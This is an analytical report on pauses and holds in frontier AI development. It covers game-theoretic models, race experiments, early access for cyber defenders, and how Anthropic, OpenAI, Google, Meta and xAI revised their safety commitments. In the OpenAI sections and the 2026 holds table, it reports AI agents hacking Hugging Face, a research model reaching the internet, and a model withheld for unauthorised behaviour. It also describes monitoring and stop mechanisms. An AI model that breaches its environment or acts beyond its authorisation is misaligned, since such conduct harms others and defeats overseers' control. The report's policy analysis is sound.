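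Suppose two developers promise each other to hold their models back for 60 days, and each decides every day whether to keep waiting. If both wait, each gets 3 that day. If only one breaks the promise, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 1. On day 60, each developer does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does, and the other has no later day on which to retaliate. Both therefore break it. On day 59, each knows that the other will break the promise the next day regardless, so neither has a reason to wait, and both break it then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier day, so both developers break the promise on day 1.

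The reasoning is slightly different for a public release, because it happens only once. Each developer wants to launch the day before the other, so both keep moving their planned dates earlier until they would lose more than they gain by launching another day sooner.

Suppose instead that the developers don't know which day of the hold will be the last. The hold survives from each day to the next with probability q, and both developers stop waiting for good after any breach. A developer that breaks the promise gains 2 at once but loses 2 on every later day that the hold would have lasted. The expected number of those days is q/(1 − q), so waiting is worthwhile if q is at least one half.

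Each "day" in this example represents the time the other developer needs to notice a breach and respond. If that takes months, the hold may well be over before anyone can retaliate, and the developer that breaches it loses little. An outside review as slow as METR's study of Anthropic could not sustain a 60-day agreement.

A fixed end date suits defenders, but rivals who each hold back because the others do have more reason to keep doing so if they don't know when the period of restraint will end. Ending it when a condition is met, rather than on a set date, creates that uncertainty.

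Unravelling is still far from inevitable. A penalty larger than the gain from a breach would stop it. Developers that expect to need each other's cooperation in later holds have a reason to comply even on the last day of this one. A developer that thinks its rival may keep its word also has a reason to wait until near the end. Most importantly, the argument applies only to reciprocal holds. OpenAI's staging of GPT-2 and Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview were each one company's decision. A company that waits alone doesn't rely on the threat of retaliation and only has to decide each day whether the benefits of waiting still outweigh the drawbacks.

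### What people did when they played the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition to build AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Most had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each turn, the teams simultaneously chose policies and allocated research effort, and they could keep these choices secret. A facilitator then decided the results. A dice roll usually determined whether the advanced AI at the end of the game was safe.

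In these games, technology companies nearly always ended up racing when research was public. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Deception was common. One company signed a treaty against advancing AI capabilities until the safety research was complete, then did the forbidden research in secret. Races often led to negotiations near the end, but time pressure usually prevented a satisfactory deal. When teams hastily drafted an agreement, one side often broke it, and the game's last minutes turned into cyber or military conflict. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on rigorous verification.

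The unravelling argument predicts the broken promises seen in the closing minutes, but they could have other causes. Late agreements were rushed, and the most powerful AI tended to arrive on the final turn, so the reward for cheating was highest then. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report in how many games an agreement failed.

The evidence also consists largely of the facilitators' own impressions. The three facilitators helped to design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper with a fourth author, who ran the sessions in which they pooled their recollections. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Because they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, the fact that companies did so is weak evidence. Players came mostly by word of mouth from groups already interested in AI risk. The games are more useful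 for showing how an agreement might fail than for estimating how often agreements would fail.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on a simpler race, with 338 people recruited online. Each played a company competing with another to develop a technology. In every round the players chose Safe or Unsafe, with the payoffs in the table above. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players never knew in advance when the game would end. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

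Every Unsafe choice raised a player's chance of a setback, which wiped out all their earnings but applied only if they won or tied. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The incentives resemble those in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in that each player is tempted to be slightly less careful than the rival. In a nine-round game in the 90% group, each player earns 59 points if both always choose Safe, and can expect about 7 if both always choose Unsafe. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points.

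People chose Unsafe often in all three groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful and that players' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe when the opponent had just done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds were roughly 1.8 times as high.

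The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which only the player in question had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being ahead was in the opposite direction. These analyses were exploratory, so the results need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

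Every participant also faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased unsafe play. It also can't test whether a known last day makes cooperation unravel. Its most useful finding for holds is that one player's breach tends to precede another's, which suggests that rivals may respond to a broken hold even when the original dangers remain.

### A head start for defenders

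In the race models, caution slows a developer down. But a delay can also be useful if the right people have access to the AI system in the meantime. This is the reason for programmes such as Project Glasswing, which resemble the long-standing practice of giving software makers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models such early access as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker.

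The developer moves first. It can release a new model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender for a window of W rounds before releasing it publicly. The game lasts 48 one-week rounds. The defender and the attacker then compete over up to three software flaws. Each takes one action per round, and each action succeeds with a probability that depends on which model that side has. Any damage the attacker does counts as an equal loss to the defender. Landolt and colleagues solve this contest for every possible window by working back from the final round, then select the window that gives the developer the highest payoff.

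The attacker has less to do than the defender. Once it has found a flaw and written an exploit, it can attack in every remaining round. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. A better model speeds up the finding, writing and testing, but Landolt and colleagues assume that installation always takes nine weeks to reach full coverage. A shipped patch also lets the attacker locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

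In this calibration, if both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's losses fall only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2 units, where one unit is the damage from a round of attack on entirely unpatched users. Giving the defender Mythos Preview while the attacker still has the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cuts the losses to 9.5 units.

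The gains are "equal" only in the sense that both sides get the same model, which improves some tasks more than others. At the paper's rates for GPT-4o, an attacker needs about 39 rounds on average to produce an exploit for a single flaw, while a defender needs about 35 to ship a patch. At its rates for Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 and the defender about 10. In the last step, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the chance of writing an exploit in a given round rose from 14% to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rose only from 24% to 31%. The attacker's advantage therefore comes partly from having fewer tasks to complete and partly from estimates that recent models have improved faster at attack than at defense.

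None of those estimates comes from direct measurement. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Given benchmark results and developers' documentation, each simulated expert estimated the weekly success rates for five models. The nine-week installation time comes from industry data on how long companies take to fix flaws. No public source gives the developer's cost of waiting, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and used 0.05 units per round for their main results.

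Landolt and colleagues' headline figure, that early access is the developer's best choice in 80–95% of draws, comes from varying the success rates. For each of four upgrades from one model to the next, they drew 150 sets of rates at random around the panel's averages, with a spread matching the panel's disagreement. Some period of early access beat both immediate release and withholding in 80% of draws for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and in 95% for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The figure therefore measures how robust the conclusion is to disagreement among five personas of one language model. It isn't the probability that early access is the right policy, because every draw uses the same game structure.

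The best length of the window is less certain than the case for having one. In the game, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks if there are two flaws and about 12 weeks if there is one. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale within three months of announcing Mythos Preview, though with safeguards that the game does not include.

The developer's payoff in the game is the defender's welfare minus the cost of delay, so "best for the developer" gives damage to other people the same weight as the developer's own costs. A developer that counted only its own costs would release immediately. At a delay cost of 0.05 units per round, the 24-week window costs 1.2 units and saves the defender about 3.5. If delay cost more than about 0.145 units per round, immediate release would be better than the 24-week window, though a shorter window could still be worthwhile.

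Competition could easily push the cost that high, but the game has no rival developer to take the developer's customers during the window or sell the attacker an equivalent model. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work. They cite some practical evidence that a head start can be useful. Mozilla reported that it used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

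### A hold delays each actor only until it finds a substitute

Commey removes the assumption that attackers must wait for the release. A hold delays a given actor only until that actor gets something good enough by another route, such as theft, a competitor's product or an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). In Commey's model the wait for a substitute is exponential, which means that the chance of finding one in the next week is the same however long the search has already lasted. If the average wait is m months and the hold lasts h months, the expected delay is

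m × (1 − e^(−h/m)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Suppose a substitute takes four months on average. A three-month hold then delays the actor by about 2.1 months, because there is a 53% chance that it finds the substitute before the hold ends. These figures are an illustration and do not come from Commey's paper. The table extends them to longer holds.

| Average wait for a substitute | Delay from a 3-month hold | From a 6-month hold | From a 12-month hold |
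|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 months | 3.8 months |
| 7 months | 2.4 months | 4.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 12.6 months | 2.7 months | 4.8 months | 7.7 months |

Each extra month that a developer holds back a model adds less expected delay than the month before, and the total can never exceed the average wait for a substitute. The cost to the developer may not shrink in the same way, so a long hold is harder to justify when substitutes arrive quickly.

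The four- and seven-month rows use the newest available estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute's internal tests from January to September 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months was somewhat longer, but it covered a different group of competitors. The 12.6-month row is Commey's baseline for sophisticated attackers, which Commey labels illustrative.

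Commey warns against treating the lag between releases as the time an attacker needs. Some attackers may steal a model before any open equivalent exists, and others can't use an open model when it appears. For example, Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. An open model can also be cheaper to use. The Institute estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These comparisons cover only cybersecurity, and the estimated lag rests partly on a small set of long simulated attacks that the Institute considers weaker evidence than its other tests.

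The results also depend on the assumption that waiting times are exponential, which means some actors get a substitute within a few days and others wait for years. If every actor instead had to wait for the same open model, due exactly four months after the hold began, a three-month hold would delay them all by three months and a six-month hold by only four. A developer that knew roughly when the next comparable model would appear could therefore plan a better hold than the averages suggest.

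When access to a model is restricted, both attackers and defenders need substitutes, and defenders may be slower to find them. A criminal group can steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, while a small hospital probably can't. Commey shows that when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, a restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders. Releasing the model could still be worse, because release would also give the capability to casual attackers who would never have found a substitute.

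Early access for selected defenders is meant to solve this problem. Commey's model estimates how likely they are to install their protections in time. At its illustrative rates, defenders take about five months on average to install protections, and attackers take 12.6 months to find a substitute. The 24-week window from *The Oracle's Gambit* would succeed 58% of the time. If attackers needed only four months, it would succeed 42% of the time, and no window, however long, would succeed more than about 45% of the time. When attackers find substitutes quickly, helping defenders install protections faster helps more than lengthening the window.

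Commey also compared four policies (permanent control, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions) under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Early access was best in 31% of the combinations and safeguarded open weights in 44%. These shares changed considerably when Commey changed how widely the assumptions could vary, with the share for permanent control ranging from 8% to 32%. Neither these shares nor the 80–95% reported in *The Oracle's Gambit* measures how likely a policy is to be right. The two sets of figures differ partly because Commey includes more policies, independent substitutes and the wider benefits of open access.

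Commey points out that restricting access can protect a developer's subscription revenue and keep users dependent on it, whether or not the restriction improves security. Conversely, a company may publish a model's weights to undercut a competitor's product, while other people bear the harm from misuse. A hold therefore tests a developer's resistance to competition only if the developer loses business by keeping it.

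## Written safety commitments and what became of them

Since 2023 several frontier developers have published promises about when they would stop training or releasing models, and most have revised them. Anthropic's record is the fullest because it publishes each version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a list of changes. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Anthropic writes the list itself, but anyone can check it against the texts.

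### Anthropic's promise to pause

The 2023 policy sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Its central promise, as quoted by PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models outgrew the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

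The promise specified which capabilities would trigger it and what condition would end it, and neither depended on what rivals did. But Anthropic could always rewrite the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not adopt similar rules.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the think tank GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. For more dangerous capabilities, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are safe, but writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations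 "unilaterally".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contains a promise to delay, in an appendix on competitors that describes three situations. The wording of the three situations is the same in version 3.0 and version 3.4 (July 2026).

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
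| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

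No commitment in the table requires a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers take the fewest precautions when the race is close. Anthropic's promise to match the others no longer binds it if even one rival is careless.

Anthropic does not define a "significant lead" in months or test scores, and its promise ends when the company itself stops believing it has one. If US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, Anthropic may seldom have a significant lead. Its promise is slightly less cautious than the policy of the leader in that model who considers losing as bad as a disaster, because Anthropic may stop waiting while it still has a small lead.

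"Highly capable" also has a strict definition. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI research by AI has dramatically accelerated progress, which Anthropic defines as two years of normal progress in one. If effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the accelerated rate. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon would not trigger the promise to delay.

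In July 2026 Anthropic clarified the definition in a way that makes it harder to meet. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but other sources of progress shrank enough to leave the overall pace unchanged, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that a steady trend gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration, the danger it wants the threshold to capture.

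In November, Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported that METR had found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Taken at face value, that nearly meets the test if the baseline is progress without AI, but it doesn't show whether the test is met if the baseline is the fastest past progress. The promise to delay therefore depends partly on a baseline that Anthropic chose for itself.

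### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics replied

Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy itself gives a more substantial reason, which Anthropic calls a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued with weak precautions, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

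In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It also confirmed that it would no longer keep its commitment to pause or delay when its models outpaced its safety measures.

Another possible reason is that the old thresholds had become hard to apply. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic could therefore expect to face the old rule's heavier requirements soon, or to argue about whether it already did. Either prospect would have given it a reason to rewrite the rule even without a rival.

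The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety commitment worthless. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic retreated because of competitive pressure, an account he finds oversimplified but not wrong. Defenders of the change say the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Critics reply that employees had told them it was binding and had cited it as the reason to trust a company building dangerous models.

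Both sides are partly right. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy and announced the change, so it did not secretly ignore a rule in force. But the value of a promise to pause depends on the company keeping it when a pause would hurt its business. If the company can withdraw the promise then, outsiders mainly learn from it what the company intended when it wrote it.

Anthropic's argument about a lone pause has some force, because a developer that stops training cannot stop its rivals. But any developer that thought itself more careful than the rest could make the same argument. If all of them adopted Anthropic's appendix, the industry could settle into either of two stable patterns. In one, all developers are careful and each has to match the others. In the other, at least one is careless, no one has a clear lead, and none has to delay. The appendix gives developers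 a reason to stay in the careful pattern once they are in it, but it doesn't give them a way to get there.

Anthropic rewrote the promise so that it was no longer binding. The company said at the time that competition contributed, but it also blamed the lack of regulation and didn't point to any particular move by a rival. The evidence therefore doesn't show that competition was decisive.

### After version 3.0

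Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause when none of the three situations applied. Version 3.1 (April 2026) made explicit that it could. By July the appendix also stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This adds little to the promise, because the company can consider pausing and decide against it.

Anthropic's later revisions tightened some rules and loosened others. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in running the company, the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In these published reports, the company explains how dangerous its models are and why it thinks their benefits justify the risk. In July it began requiring itself to disclose, in general terms, when it had redacted a public report. But the same revision cut the number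 of employees entitled to see the unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth.

The procedure for changing the policy offers weak protection. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object.

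In late 2026, after its promise to pause had ended and when no public rule required it, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run and paused the release of new frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, at a time of mounting criticism from the AI safety community. If investors reward a pause, or at least don't punish it, competition may put less pressure on a company that pauses than Anthropic feared in February, though one day's share price is slight evidence for this.

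### Smaller promises in the same policy

Anthropic's lesser-known commitments are useful for comparison because rivals play little visible part in them. The 2023 policy required new safety evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest set three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months, which made the next deadline easier to meet. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly, and that the three extra days had improved the results.

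The same review also found that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one domain, testers had not designed the evaluations with the safety margin the policy required, which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than a minimal risk. Outsiders know about them because the company reported them, and few developers have published a comparable list of their failures.

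The changelog also settles part of the dispute over AI Safety Level 4, which Anthropic had promised to define before it built a model at Level 3. In version 2.1, effective on 31 March 2025, the company wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" that commitment, because dangerous capabilities don't fall into neat levels. Critics were right that Anthropic rewrote the commitment, but it did so publicly, before it released a model under Level 3 protections in May.

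On 14 May, Anthropic changed the requirements for Level 3 security again. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who decides to steal the model. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly affect the risk at that level, since misuse was more likely to come through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. That argument may be sound, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it.

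Anthropic kept some of its promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. In April it said it had met two goals from its new safety roadmap by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Anthropic describes roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Both goals involved starting or writing something, which a company can do without delaying a model.

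### OpenAI's competitor clause

Some developers write the possibility of retreat into the rule itself. A competitor clause is a passage in a developer's rules that lets it relax a safeguard because of what rivals do. In the clause that OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the trigger is another frontier developer's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would then be free to "adjust our requirements", on four conditions:

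- It must rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The reasoning behind the clause is that OpenAI's model adds less risk if criminals can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's model. Refusing that help then prevents less harm, while the safeguards still burden honest customers. This reasoning works best when the two models are close substitutes and badly when OpenAI's is cheaper, more capable or easier to use, because its safeguards then still stop some attackers.

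Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. The clause could encourage a race to the bottom. The last condition would limit this by requiring OpenAI to stay more careful than the rival that triggered the clause, but a developer could meet that condition and still move most of the way towards the least careful company in the field. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. A committee of its safety leaders makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

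OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's appendix. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards unless a rival has released something dangerous, and to announce any relaxation of them. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful, and doesn't promise to announce when it stops believing it has a lead. An outsider would therefore be more likely to notice OpenAI using its clause than Anthropic deciding it no longer has to delay.

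The April 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI moved that risk to its rules on model behavior and its policies against political misuse. According to Fortune, this made mandatory tests for election disinformation voluntary. OpenAI's announcement does not connect the change to a competitor.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, this time because of its own models. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face the month before, and an upcoming model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both as signs of growing risk. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the framework dated from 2023, and the company said it was applying tougher safeguards than before when it scaled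 up the later stages of training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The company's willingness to accept that overhead suggests it was not looking for an excuse to relax its safeguards.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The document still cited the April 2025 framework, so the competitor clause was presumably in force then. On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and external release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection and automatically stops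 the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI has a mechanism that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These rules are stricter than the ones OpenAI had in April 2025, even though competition was intense when it adopted them. It most likely did so because the incidents involved its own systems. Harm to another company, with outside investigators and public attention, gives a developer a motive for caution that a forecast of future risk does not.

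### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers also made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did, sometimes less openly. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that some precautions reduce risk much less if only one company takes them. It presented these precautions as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. A year later, Anthropic similarly separated its own plans from its advice to everyone. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not list conditions it would have to meet before declining to adopt the precautions.

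Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also of February 2025, committed the company to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk level, and not to release any model at its high level until it had reduced the risk. But a model reached the critical level only if it would uniquely enable a type of catastrophe Meta had described. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta's would arguably no longer meet that test. Meta could then reassess the model and get the same result as a competitor clause without relaxing any rule.

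xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a more numerical approach in August 2025. One of its targets was for its models to lie less than half the time on a standard test of honesty. A number like that makes a breach easier to detect, but it doesn't help much if the threshold is so lenient.

### Documents that arrived late

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The promise to publish is one of the easier ones to check because the deadline and the documents were public.

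Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul promise was made public. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the Paris summit or as it began. Those companies met the deadline, though some of the smaller signatories did not. Writing a document is much easier than delaying a model, so meeting this deadline is weak evidence of how a company would treat a hold.

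xAI met the date only in form. On 10 February 2025 it published a draft that applied to future models and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May without one, and the framework appeared on 20 August, more than three months late. This was plain slippage of a due date. Meanwhile, in July, xAI released Grok 4, a new flagship model, so the missing framework did not hold up its products. That sequence suggests that the company gave releases priority over safety documents, but it does not show that any one rival caused the delay.

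Whether Google kept its promise to publish reports on important new public models, which it had made along with other companies, depends on what counts as a release. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, on 16 April. It told critics that the March version was experimental and that the documentation would follow with general availability. The card was on time by that definition, but about three weeks late if the March opening counts as a release, as the critics held. The critics' definition fits the purpose of the promise better, because members of the public were already using the model during those weeks.

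### How long testers had

A developer can publish every safety document on schedule and still leave too little time for the tests they describe. The first detailed allegations of rushed testing concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that employees had felt pressured to finish testing for catastrophic risks in one week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

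In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months for that model and discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's updated framework, which emphasized automated tests, came shortly after these reports.

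Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. It helps less when an expert has to find a danger that nobody thought to ask about, as apparently happened with GPT-4. The length of a test is therefore an imperfect measure of its quality, but testers who have only a week cannot find a danger that takes two months to discover.

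OpenAI's testing period is best described as shortened. The company had not publicly promised a minimum number of days, so it did not miss a deadline. The sources were anonymous, but insiders gave two newspapers similar accounts nine months apart, and OpenAI disputed the consequences more than the durations. This case is among the better evidence here that competition cuts into safety work, because people who took part gave competition as the reason.

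The European Union sets a minimum of 20 business days for outside evaluators, which no frontier company appeared to exceed in 2026. Twenty business days is longer than the week some testers reportedly had for o3, but much shorter than the six months for GPT-4. Anthropic also asks the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. It sends them each report within a week of giving it to the board, and says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report. Until Anthropic manages that, reviewers may be criticising a decision the company has already made.

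### Pledges that wait for rivals

The best-known proposal for a joint hold is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the important developers, and governments were to impose it if developers could not arrange it quickly. Neither developers nor governments put a pause in place. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced xAI four months later. The letter fits none of the five outcomes because the hold never began.

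Anthropic's conditional pledge of June 2026 and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 likewise depend on rivals joining. A developer that expects its rivals to refuse loses nothing by signing such a pledge, and it can't break the pledge until they accept. Its signature is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in a real pause.

Conditional pledges can still be useful because they let a developer say it would wait if its rivals did too, without giving up its lead. If enough rivals do the same, each learns that the others might accept a joint hold. To lead to an actual hold, the pledge has to specify which rivals must join, what they must stop doing and how everyone will know that they have stopped. Otherwise, each signatory can decide for itself that the condition has not been met.

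## Models that developers held back by their own decision in 2026

A pledge that depends on rivals' actions may never take effect. But in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also held back models and training runs by their own decision, and Google restricted one launch. The table lists these holds. "None cited" means the developer did not link the hold to a rival's release.

| What the developer held back | Announced length or exit condition | Actual length | Reason given | Rival releases during the hold | Who can confirm the dates | Outcome |
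|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | No date; until safeguards could block its most dangerous outputs | 63 days, 7 April to 9 June; since February by Anthropic's account | Misuse for cyberattacks | None cited | Anyone, for April and June; only Anthropic, for February | Preview stayed restricted; Anthropic released the safeguarded Fable 5 |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced afterwards | Two weeks, before 18 August | Securing research systems | None cited | Only OpenAI | Training resumed |
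| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until smaller runs gave more evidence of alignment | Start unknown; ended 28 August | Checking safeguards and model behaviour | None cited | Only OpenAI | Run went ahead |
| Wide release of GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | "Over the coming days" from 3 September | About a week | Cyber risk | None cited | Customers | Subscribers got the model without its full cyber abilities |
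| Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in added safeguards | 6 to 11 days, ending 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | Only OpenAI | Training resumed; OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | No date; until it met OpenAI's standards | 50 days until a successor came out | Unauthorised behaviour | Claude Fable 5.2, several Gemini 4 models | Anyone can see that it was not on sale | Apparently never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed |
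| Wide release of Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Google and its early customers | Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | January at the earliest, later if safety work falls short | Still in force in early December | Protecting the weights, improving alignment | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | Anthropic, with some support from its prospectus | Open |
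| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve | Start unknown; in force on 30 November | Classifiers below the company's standard | Unknown without a start date | Anyone can see a release; only Anthropic knows which models were ready | Open |
| Full internal use of one Anthropic model | During further testing and work on controls | Undisclosed | Monitoring and controls needed strengthening | Unknown without dates | Only Anthropic | Undisclosed |

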